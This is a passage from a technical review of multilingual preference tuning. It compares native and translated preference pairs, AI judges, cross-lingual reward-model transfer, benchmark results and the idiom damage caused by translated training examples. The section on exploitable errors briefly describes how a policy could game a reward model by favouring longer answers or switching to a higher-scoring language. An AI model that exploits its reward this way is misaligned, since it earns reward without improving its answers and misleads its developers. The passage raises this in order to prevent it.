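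Annotators can produce more data in nearly the same time. In the text-span project, marking phrases they liked or disliked added only 36 seconds. The researchers then made a synthetic pair from each disliked phrase, so one comparison produced 10.4 pairs on average. These pairs come from the same two answers, so they are less useful than ten separate comparisons. But the method would suit fluency well, because a native speaker can point to the exact phrase that sounds translated.

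Volunteers cost nothing per label. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site collected over 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French. Many votes are unusable for a given purpose. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes what makes French voters prefer an answer, started with 641,277 conversation turns and kept 137,293 votes after dropping ties, turns without a vote and turns in other languages.

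The French data also comes with licence terms that rule out training on answers from proprietary models and some open ones, so a developer can't run DPO on the whole collection. The site doesn't record users' age, education or region. Termignon and colleagues warn that some users may vote without reading both answers, and that votes may favour long, confident or emoji-filled answers.

Paid annotators disagree too. On HH-RLHF, a widely used English dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, two annotators agree on only about 63% of pairs. Clear instructions probably help. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) gave native speakers detailed scoring guidelines and screened out unreliable raters. Agreement on their five-point ratings averaged 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

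### Translated pairs, AI labels and known quality gaps

Machine translation lets a developer reuse comparisons that someone else has paid for. In Okapi's comparisons, both the prompts and the answers are translated. A label based on factual accuracy should still be correct after translation, but one based on graceful English may not be, since the preferred answer can become the clumsier of the two.

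AI labels are cheap because a model can score thousands of answers in an hour. In the worked example, generating 64 answers per prompt and scoring them with a reward model cost about a quarter of a cent per finished pair. A commercial judge costs more, but usually less than a cent per pair.

An AI judge's errors depend on the task. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 labelled maths answers correctly only 55.6% of the time. A procedure with several checking steps raised this to 80.0%, while the price per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. On open-ended questions, the judge can be about as reliable as one person. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 and three students compared 400 pairs of English answers. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority 68.6% of the time and with individual students 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a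 judge's systematic biases matter more than its random errors because they skew every comparison in the same direction.

A developer can skip judging when one answer is very likely to be better. The delta-learning experiments, for example, always treated a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) used human corrections of machine translations, with the edited version as the chosen answer and the raw translation as the rejected one. In one German pair, the machine had left the English word "turncoat" in the sentence, and the human editor had replaced it with "Verräter" (traitor).

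This reuses work that editors have already done, but editors don't improve every sentence. In another of the German examples, the chosen and rejected answers are identical, so the pair is useless for training. Simple filtering would remove such pairs. Pairs in which the editor made an unnecessary change are harder to find.

### What a native comparison contains

Native speakers can compare answers that differ in ways English doesn't capture. For example, "sees neste gang" and "jeg vil se deg neste gang" could both be translations of "see you next time". Native speakers also ask different questions and know things that people rarely write down.

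Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested the value of local cultural knowledge. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated answers to 3,490 questions, mostly about their own cultures, including social norms, local foods and proverbs. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a preference pair. Guo and colleagues then ran DPO on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using either these pairs or a translated part of UltraFeedback. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 against human reference answers.

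| Model | Arabic: before | Translated pairs | Native pairs | Chinese: before | Translated pairs | Native pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

On average across the four models, the translated pairs produced about three quarters of the native pairs' gain in Arabic, but only a sixth in Chinese. The Arabic comparison favours translation because there were about 2,000 translated pairs and only 644 native questions. The two Chinese sets were similar in size.

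The experiment doesn't separate native judgement from subject matter, because the native pairs covered cultural questions like those in the test, while the translated ones covered general requests. Translating good English questions about Chinese customs might have closed part of the gap. Preference tuning also couldn't make up for missing knowledge. Further pretraining on Japanese text raised the Japanese scores of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models by one to three points, while preference tuning afterwards added at most 0.4 points.

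Some of the relevant cultural knowledge is hard to find online. Chinese annotators could answer 96% of the questions about social norms and all the questions about everyday life without looking anything up. The best of the top ten Google results for each question scored less than 3 out of 10 on average. Yet Qwen2.5 72B scored above 8 on both kinds of question, so a strong model may be able to provide labels for a culture that is well represented in its training data.

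### Preferences that differ between people

Some comparisons have no correct answer because people want different things. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to ordinary requests. Some answers were written to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to emphasise security or self-expression. For example, a grieving person might or might not want a reply that mentions faith. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests. The models' English answers fell in a narrow range of values that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

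Hiring more annotators won't capture a wider range of preferences if all the answers they see are alike. When models wrote four answers independently, most sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, so annotators couldn't choose one. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

The change also made preferences easier to learn. The researchers trained two Llama models to favour particular values, using GPT-4o to label the pairs and judge the results. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals, while those fine-tuned on independently written answers won only slightly more often than chance. Asking for varied answers adds almost nothing to a developer's costs and may help more than extra labels.

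Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people from many backgrounds. PRISM records who made each choice, but 99% of its comparisons are in English, so it is more useful for comparing populations than languages. Their dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

Models that have been preference-tuned may be poor judges of unfamiliar preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared the internal vectors that models produce for chosen and rejected answers. On standard preference datasets, the average vectors for the two kinds of answer were further apart after supervised and preference tuning. On PRISM, grouped by annotators' location and age, the averages were distinct in the pretrained model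 but much closer, or indistinguishable, after tuning. This evidence is indirect, because a model could still judge correctly when the averages are close.

These concerns matter less for most requests, which depend mainly on correctness and clarity, because most judgements of those qualities should agree across languages. An arithmetic error or a muddled explanation is a fault in any language. Translated pairs worked well in Arabic, even on a test about local culture, which supports this view. The survey also found large differences within every country, with most people near the middle on both scales, so nationality alone is a poor guide to what a reader wants. A sensible division is to use translated or AI labels for correctness and clarity, and to save native speakers' time for idiom, manners and local knowledge.

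### Starting from other languages' preferences

Lin and colleagues tried to make 100 target-language pairs go further through meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from a few new examples. The algorithm takes a trial training step on one language's pairs and then measures the loss on other pairs in that language. It adjusts the starting weights $\omega$ to reduce the loss after the trial step, averaged over languages $\tau$:

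$$\min_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\mathcal{L}_\tau\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_\tau(\omega)\big)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step. They used about 12,000 pairs from each of four languages for this stage, and then ran ordinary DPO on 100 pairs in the target language. The table gives win rates against the untrained model. Joint training used the same multilingual data without the trial steps.

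| Model and target language | DPO on 100 pairs only | Joint training, then 100 pairs | Meta-learning, then 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 270M, French | 53.8% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, French | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, Romanian | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |

For the larger model, meta-learning added 5 to 8 points over ordinary DPO in three Romance languages, but only 1 to 5 points over joint training. The small model gained more, but those gains may be overstated, because its ordinary DPO version reached only 54.0% in French even with 40,000 preference pairs, which suggests poor training settings.

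More target-language data can also remove meta-learning's advantage. BLOOM reached 64.9% with ordinary DPO on 8,000 French pairs, compared with 59.9% with meta-learning and 100 pairs. With 40,000 pairs, joint training did better than meta-learning in all three languages.

The main experiments used Okapi's translated pairs, so they don't show whether the method can learn preferences that exist only in the target language. The evaluation also relied on reward models trained on the full preference dataset, which a developer with 100 pairs wouldn't have.

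### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif used a model's internal vectors to label new pairs. They took the vector $h(y)$ from the middle layers at the last token of each answer, and used 500 labelled pairs to train a simple classifier, or probe:

$$p(y)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(y)+b\big).$$

The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs by marking the answer with the higher $p$ as chosen. Training the probe took less than a minute on one graphics card.

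On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with the human annotator on 58% to 62% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement between people. Models prompted to judge the pairs themselves performed near chance, even at 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often DPO with probe labels beat DPO with different numbers of human labels, counting ties as half a win.

| Model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
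|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 59.2% | 53.0% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2% | 46.8% | 36.8% | 30.3% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5% | 53.0% | 41.2% | 32.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.7% | 53.0% | 43.5% | 34.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.6% | 51.1% | 33.9% | 26.6% | 27.0% |

With DPO, 500 labels and a probe therefore worked about as well as 1,000 human labels. That saving is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold reduction Galatolo and Beloucif suggest. Their strongest results came from IPO, where a model trained on probe labels often beat one trained on 50,000 human labels. But on two other datasets, IPO with probe labels did worse than IPO with random labels in all ten comparisons. The strong IPO results are more likely due to poor IPO settings than to unusually good labels.

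A test on the PRISM dataset came closer to the intended use. The probe learned from 500 labels by Africans aged 18 to 24 and then labelled the rest of the dataset. In six of eight comparisons, a model trained with the probe's labels gave answers that were textually more similar to those the group had chosen than a model trained on all the group's own labels did. Both exceptions used DPO. Members of the group didn't rate the models' answers.

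### Confidence weighting for noisy pairs

CAPO, the method of Pokharel and colleagues, aims to give noisy multilingual pairs less influence. It drops DPO's reference model and adds a ratio to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The CAPO study trained Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter on 800 pairs of edited and raw translations, 100 for each of eight languages. On a chat test in seven languages, the model trained with CAPO averaged 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the original model. Three of those seven languages were absent from the training data. But the German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07, and each language had only 80 test samples.

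The ratio probably doesn't work as intended. Pokharel and colleagues say that it grows when the model clearly favours the chosen answer, but it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative. If they are −40 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one, the ratio is 0.8. Swapping the two values raises it to 1.25. The improvement may therefore come from something else, such as dropping the reference model. The experiment still shows that a few hundred pairs made from existing translation work can be useful.

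### The cost of native evaluation

A developer who trains entirely on synthetic labels still needs native speakers to check the result. Whitehouse and colleagues collected 81,014 human annotations for 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties, or about 137 pairs per variety. At least three people rated each pair. Without special training, the best of eight language-model judges matched the human verdict (better, worse or tied) only 59.2% of the time, even when it saw both answers and the scoring guidelines.

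They then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on these ratings and used it to tune a model of the same size. Human raters confirmed that the tuned model had improved. Language-model evaluation also showed an improvement but overstated it by 0.6 points.

The Norwegian raters each spent 15 to 20 hours on 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per comparison. Having three people each rate 300 pairs would therefore take 45 to 60 hours in total and cost about $1,300 to $5,400 at Zhang and colleagues' rates. That is at least 25 times the computing cost of making 20,000 synthetic pairs and training on them. With 300 pairs, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is almost six percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many pairs. A small team should therefore budget for native evaluation before it buys training labels.

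## Using a reward model in a language it was not trained on

A developer who can't pay for comparisons by native speakers may still be able to use a reward model trained on English comparisons. In reward-model transfer, a model trained on preferences in one language scores answers in another. For a Norwegian chat model, an English-trained reward model would score "sees neste gang" and other candidate answers, and the policy would learn only from Norwegian text. In policy transfer, the developer tunes the policy on English pairs and hopes that its Norwegian improves too. Reward-model transfer should be easier because the reward model only has to recognise a better Norwegian answer, not write one.

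### Swapping reward models between six languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a separate reward model for each of German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They started from mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, and trained it on people's ratings of summaries as good or bad. They tried every reward model on every language, to pick the best of 64 summaries and to train a policy with PPO. A smaller experiment covered chat answers in English, Spanish and Russian.

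The table shows win rates against the supervised model for the best of 64 summaries. The judge was PaLM-2-L, a large Google model.

| Language of the summaries | Own reward model | English reward model | Weakest foreign reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 59.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 56.3% |

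The English reward model beat the target language's own reward model in all five languages, and a second judge, GPT-4, gave the same result. In Russian, all five foreign reward models did better than the Russian one. Transfer failed in four of the 30 cross-language combinations, where the Russian and Vietnamese reward models picked German and English summaries slightly worse than the supervised model's usual ones.

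Human raters checked some of the English and Spanish results. For Spanish summaries, the English reward model's picks had a win rate of 67.4%, and the Spanish reward model's picks 69.0%. For Spanish chat answers, the figures were 52.0% and 56.4%. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, so the margin of error is nearly ten points. The raters therefore confirmed that a reward model trained in another language can improve summaries, but not that it works better than one trained in the target language.

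English may have done well partly because its reward model was trained on about 14,000 ratings, while the others had 7,700 to 8,700. Data size can't explain the Russian results, though, since the Turkish and Vietnamese reward models had about as many ratings as the Russian one.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language is harder to over-optimise. If Spanish ratings happen to favour certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use those words. An English reward model may likewise favour certain English words, but a Spanish policy rarely writes them. The paper's direct evidence is thin, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its training language and 63% when it scored text in another.

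Training a new reward model on ratings translated into the target language brought no benefit. The average win rate was 57.5%, compared with 58.8% when using the original reward model directly.

### English preferences against their translations

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), Hong, Lee and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs from five public datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two reward models on each version, one starting from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Qwen2.5 3B. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark that covers chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning.

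| Test language | Llama, trained on the test language | Llama, trained on English | Qwen, trained on the test language | Qwen, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

English-trained reward models scored higher than target-language ones in every row, by an average of 4.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen. Most of the lead came from reasoning, where it averaged 14.0 points for Llama and 9.4 for Qwen, compared with 1.7 and 1.2 in the other three categories. The reasoning questions are about programming and maths, and a Python program is the same in Korean as in English. Machine translation may also have damaged the code in the training pairs, which would hurt the target-language models most in this category.

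Chinese chat was the main exception. The English-trained Llama model was right on 54.7% of those pairs, barely better than guessing and 14 points worse than the Chinese-trained model. With Qwen, the English-trained model was 11 points worse. The average would have misled a developer building a Chinese chat assistant, because the English-trained Llama model's 27-point lead in reasoning offsets its loss in chat.

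English training's lead also nearly vanished in a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, where it averaged 0.4 points. In Spanish, English training was slightly behind. At this size, the choice of training language made little difference to the average over the four languages. The best reward model, trained on Spanish translations, scored 77.0%, against 76.0% for the one trained on English.

Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to make preference pairs. Qwen2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones. GPT-4o compared the DPO-tuned model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Pairs labelled by the English-trained reward model raised the win rate in all four languages, with the largest gain, 9.3 points, in Spanish. They worked better than pairs labelled by the target-language reward model in three languages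 and equally well in Chinese. These win rates aren't corrected for answer length.

### Why English training might transfer best

Hong and colleagues propose that English training disturbs the base model's knowledge of other languages least. To measure the disturbance, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and took the internal vector at the end of each version. They stacked the five vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_5$, which measure how far the vectors extend in five perpendicular directions. The measure is the share of the largest one:

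$$f = \frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5}.$$

$f$ is 1 if all five vectors point the same way and 0.2 if they are equally long and perpendicular to each other. For two vectors of equal length, $f$ rises from 0.63 to 0.81 when the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.5 to 0.9. So if $f$ rises during training, the model's vectors for different languages have become more alike, and the model may have lost information specific to each language.

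English training changed $f$ least and Korean training changed it most. The changes were larger in Llama, where English training also had the larger lead. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since nobody changed the representations directly to see whether accuracy changed too. Poor translations could cause both effects, because noisy text may change the network more while improving it less. Either explanation could account for Llama doing better on the Korean test after training on Spanish translations (70.7%) than on Korean ones (67.3%).

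### Why ranking within a language can be enough

DPO uses a reward model's scores only to decide which answer is chosen and which is rejected. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue in *CROCO*, their study of European languages, that their English-trained reward model only has to rank answers correctly within each language, even if its scores mean different things in different languages.

Suppose that $q(x,y)$ is the correct score for an answer, and that in language $\ell$ the reward model instead gives

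$$r_\ell(x,y) = a_\ell\, q(x,y) + b_\ell(x), \qquad a_\ell > 0.$$

If $a_\ell$ is 0.5 and $b_\ell$ is 3, the two Norwegian lines score 4.0 and 3.25 instead of 2.0 and 0.5. "Sees neste gang" is still the chosen answer. A rule that picks a rejected answer two standard deviations below the average also picks the same answer, because the average and the standard deviation change along with the scores.

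The same errors have different effects in reinforcement learning. GRPO's advantages stay the same because its formula removes both the added constant and the scaling. In PPO and RLOO, only the constant cancels, so halving the differences between scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ that works in English could therefore hold the policy too close to the reference model in Norwegian.

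*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that four reward models and four judges gave the same content in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Scores also rose with the model's uncertainty about the text, but uncertainty didn't explain the whole difference between languages.

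In one example, a Skywork reward model ranked two answers correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but its scores were not comparable across the two languages. The question was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", and the better answer challenged the premise. The worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a single cut-off removed it in English and kept it in Ukrainian. This is a further reason not to filter answers with a fixed cut-off.

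When Zhang and colleagues pooled their languages, some pairs had a chosen answer in one language and a rejected answer in another. The ranking argument doesn't cover such pairs, because they require scores that are comparable across languages. Pooling was probably fairly safe with their scorer, since for the larger of their two models, average scores differed between languages by at most 0.9 points, while the standard deviation within a language was about 6.

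Errors that depend on both the language and the answer are more serious because they can reverse a ranking. After Zhou and colleagues removed each language's average score, these combinations of language and answer still accounted for 18.8% of the variance in scores. The ranking argument therefore needs support from tests of how often scorers rank answers correctly.

### Ranking accuracy in 23 languages

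Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the most widely used test, *M-RewardBench*, by translating about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed faulty ones, along with questions that make sense only in English, such as requests for rhymes. Each comparison has one better and one worse answer, so guessing scores 50%. The 2026 figures in the table are from Zhang and colleagues.

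| Scorer | Type | Tested | German | Spanish | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | Judge | 2026 | 90.8% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Reward model | 2026 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 2024 | 84.5% | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 2024 | 82.1% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| Magistral Small | Judge | 2026 | 79.6% | 80.7% | 78.9% |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 2024 | 79.3% | 79.8% | 76.2% |
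| BTRM, Qwen2 7B | Reward model | 2024 | 73.2% | 75.4% | 70.5% |

In 2024, LLM judges' scores fell by an average of 3% from English to the other languages, while reward models' scores fell by more than 8%. The best reward model, URM, dropped 20.8 points on chat. The newer Skywork model, whose preference data were all in English, has since scored higher than the 2024 judges. Some of this progress may come from exposure to the test, because its English original has been public since 2024.

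The results also show why the base model matters. Tülu 2.5 13B, a reward model built on the mostly English Llama 2, scored 74.8% in Spanish but 57.1% in Greek and 56.3% in Hindi. Good English preference data can't make up for a base model that barely handles the language of the answers. The Skywork model is built on the multilingual Qwen3, and its accuracy varies less. It averages about 91% in the six Western European languages for which Zhang and colleagues give separate results, which leaves an average of about 87% for the rest.

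A scorer can have similar averages in two languages but judge individual pairs differently. Gureja and colleagues checked whether each scorer gave the same verdict on a pair in English and in translation, and none did so consistently. Most disagreements were about chat. Fewer were about safety and reasoning, where the right answer is clearer. Fu and Liu similarly found low agreement across languages among judges.

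Judges are more reliable when given both answers together. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, the best untrained judge, GPT-4.1, matched native speakers' verdicts on 59.2% of pairs when given both answers, but on only 41.7% when it graded each alone. Ties were allowed, so guessing would match about a third of the verdicts. A team using a judge to label non-English pairs should therefore give it both answers at once.

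### Errors that a policy can exploit

A reward model that ranks 88% of pairs correctly can still train a bad policy if its errors all reward the same habit. If Wu and colleagues' hypothesis is right, word-level habits may be less of a concern, but other weaknesses carry over between languages. Their chat reward models agreed with a rule based only on length on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected by chance given the models' accuracy. A policy in any language could learn that longer answers score better, even though the reward models measure more than length.

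Because of the score differences that Zhou and colleagues found, a policy that is free to choose its language can raise its reward by answering an English question in Hindi, without improving the answer. DPO on pairs from a single language avoids this, since both answers are in that language. For reinforcement learning, a short program that gives no reward to answers in the wrong language would remove most of the incentive, though language detectors make mistakes on mixed text. When prompts contained Hindi text in an English frame, one detector labelled 44% of them as English.

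A reward model trained on English preferences may not reliably score fluency in another language. Nothing in its preference data favours the idiomatic Norwegian "sees neste gang" ("see you next time") over the literal translation "jeg vil se deg neste gang". Its base model may have learned the difference from ordinary Norwegian text, or it may have learned to favour wording close to English. Even in the second case, the policy can still become fluent, depending on which answers it generates during training.

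### Translated tests and native data

Much of the evidence for English-trained reward models comes from translated benchmarks. These contain questions from English speakers and mistakes from English-language answers. The two answers being compared also went through the same translation system, which removes much of the difference in fluency that a native speaker would notice. An English-trained reward model can therefore do well on such a benchmark even if it can't judge good style or how well an answer fits local customs. The labels seem sound, however. After corrections, native speakers agreed with 94% to 98% of them in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish.

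The target-language reward models in Hong and colleagues' experiment were also trained on translations, so the experiment compared original English pairs with degraded copies of them. It shows little about how English data would compare with pairs that native speakers wrote and labelled. Wu and colleagues used ratings of summaries in each language, and English data did well there too, at least according to the language-model judges. But a summary's accuracy and coverage can be judged in much the same way in any language.

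Tests with native data give less favourable results. For Whitehouse and colleagues' dataset, native speakers adapted the prompts to each of 47 language varieties, and models wrote the answers directly in that variety. The ratings cover fluency, tone, local expressions and local facts. Even after training on all the varieties, their 4-billion-parameter judge matched the human verdict on 82.1% of pairs in Turkish but only 37.9% in Bengali. When they trained it on English data alone, it did worse across the 47 varieties than with no training.

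That result doesn't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Correct code and safe advice are much the same in every language, so a judge can learn to recognize them from English examples, but those examples can't teach it which Bengali phrase sounds natural. The amount of data may also matter, since the English part of Whitehouse and colleagues' dataset has far fewer than 86,000 pairs.

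Whitehouse and colleagues still improved a model by tuning it with the judge trained on all varieties. The tuned model's win rate against the original was 60% when human raters in ten languages compared the two, and 80% when a related judge was used instead.

Newer data and tests make better comparisons possible. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, draws on about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in 13 languages and on votes from Chatbot Arena, about half of which are in languages other than English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces a test of reward models that covers ten cultures. An experiment could train one reward model on native pairs and another on an equal number of English pairs, then have native speakers judge the resulting policies. This would largely settle whether native pairs work better than English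 ones.

Reward models have had little testing in smaller languages. Five of the six languages in Wu and colleagues' study use the Latin alphabet, and all six have plenty of text online. M-RewardBench covers a wider range, including Arabic, Greek, Hebrew and Hindi, but not Norwegian or Swahili. Average accuracy across the scorers Gureja and colleagues tested ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and it could well be lower in languages with less data than Arabic.

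A developer working in a language the English-trained scorer hasn't been tested on can extend the 300-pair check described earlier by splitting the pairs into two groups, one where the answers differ in correctness or completeness and one where they differ mainly in wording. If the scorer agrees with native speakers on the first group but only about 50% of the time on the second, it can still label pairs for correctness.

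## Training on translated answers or on the model's own answers

An English-trained reward model can rank Norwegian answers, but the answers have to come from another source. Developers working in smaller languages usually machine-translate English example answers and use them for supervised tuning. The model then learns the translator's wording. It can also lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The alternative is to train the model on its own answers. Two recent studies compare these approaches, one across seven European languages and the other in Norwegian.

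### What translated examples do to idiom

The term translationese dates from 1986, when Gellerstam used it for the systematic features of translated text. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, simple classifiers can reliably tell translated text from native text and identify its source language. Machine translations also use a narrower range of words and word forms than native writing. Because these patterns are so regular, a language model can easily learn them.

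*Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) measured the effect in Swedish. The main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama further pretrained on Scandinavian text. Its developers then tuned it on English chat examples translated by GPT-3.5. Kunz gave the model pairs of sentences and counted how often it assigned the better sentence a higher probability per token; guessing would score 50%. In one pair, "Jag tycker om att rita" is the natural Swedish for "I enjoy drawing", while "Jag njuter av att rita" uses the dictionary equivalent of "enjoy".

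| What the pairs test | Before translated SFT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic wording against translationese | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Idioms without an English or German counterpart | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Choice of the correct word | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The model's grammar hardly changed, so an ordinary test of correct Swedish would not have shown the damage. The first row is based on only 134 pairs, but a 22-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

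A 135-million-parameter model went from preferring the idiomatic wording in 69.4% of the same kind of pairs to 50.0%, which amounts to no preference. This happened even though Kunz had told the translator, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, to write natural Swedish, and had found little obvious translationese in a sample of 20 conversations. Most of the loss came early in training, so using fewer translated examples may not prevent it.

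Kunz had no Swedish examples by native writers to compare with, so translation may not be the only cause. Chat examples are more formal than everyday Swedish, and Kunz suspects that this formality also pushed the model away from idiomatic phrases.

### Copying, selecting and comparing in seven languages

In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues compared training on translated examples with training on the model's own answers. They used rank-16 adapters to tune EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, both of which were already chat models. EuroLLM had already received supervised tuning on 10.6 million examples in many languages, according to Zhang's talk about the project, *Contrastive Self-Distillation for Multilingual Preference Tuning* (2026).

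The team took 20,000 English prompts with answers and translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They compared three ways of using this material:

- supervised tuning on the translated answers
- supervised tuning on the best of 64 answers that the model itself wrote to each prompt, as scored by the English-trained reward model
- DPO on the pairs described earlier, which match the best of those 64 answers with a much weaker one

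They ran each method on one language at a time and on all seven together. The tests were 32 fixed benchmarks of knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and language. The table gives the change in points from the original model, averaged over the seven languages. (For English, the first row uses the original answers.)

| Training | 3B, one language | 3B, all languages | 9B, one language | 9B, all languages |
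|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated answers | −4.9 | −7.5 | −3.1 | −6.3 |
| SFT on the model's best answer | −6.1 | −7.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Supervised tuning on the prepared answers lowered the score in 27 of 28 combinations of model, language and training set. The largest drop was 11.3 points, for the smaller model in Italian. With DPO, 21 of the 28 changes were smaller than one point, and no drop exceeded 1.3 points.

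DPO therefore avoided forgetting, but it added little on these benchmarks. The 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of its 14 combinations. The paper's text reports 11 improvements for the 3-billion-parameter model, but its main table shows only 7, along with 7 small losses.

Scores on a few individual tests also changed far more than the averages. The largest average gain from DPO, 3.6 points in Italian, comes almost entirely from one knowledge test, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. The 1.3-point average loss in Spanish comes from a test of regional knowledge, where the score fell from 63.4 to 53.1, while scores on the other three Spanish tests improved.

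### How much of the loss comes from translation

Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM on the original English answers alone and tested it in the other six languages. It lost 1.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 after tuning on translated answers, so about half of the loss occurred without any translated text. A model already trained on millions of examples has little to gain from 20,000 more, and training it to imitate more answers can overwrite what it learned earlier.

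A test of Danish idioms separates the two causes more clearly. EuroLLM scored 57.7 both before tuning and after tuning on English answers. Its score fell to 52.4 after tuning on translated Danish answers, and to 47.4 after tuning on translated answers in all languages. After DPO on its own Danish answers, it scored 57.9. This fits Kunz's results and suggests that translation particularly harms idiom.

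Tuning on translated answers improved reading comprehension in several languages but lowered scores on questions about local knowledge. EuroLLM's reading comprehension score in German rose from 57.4 to 63.9, while its local knowledge score fell from 41.9 to 33.3 in German and from 41.9 to 29.8 in Dutch. A developer who tested only reading comprehension would have concluded that translated answers helped.

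### Selection without comparison

*CROCO* also tests whether training on good answers is enough, without showing the model any bad ones (first table, second row). It was nearly enough for EuroLLM, which lost 0.8 points when it trained on its own best answers in one language and nothing when it trained on them in all languages. The 3-billion-parameter model did no better with its own best answers than with translated ones, and it avoided losses only with DPO.

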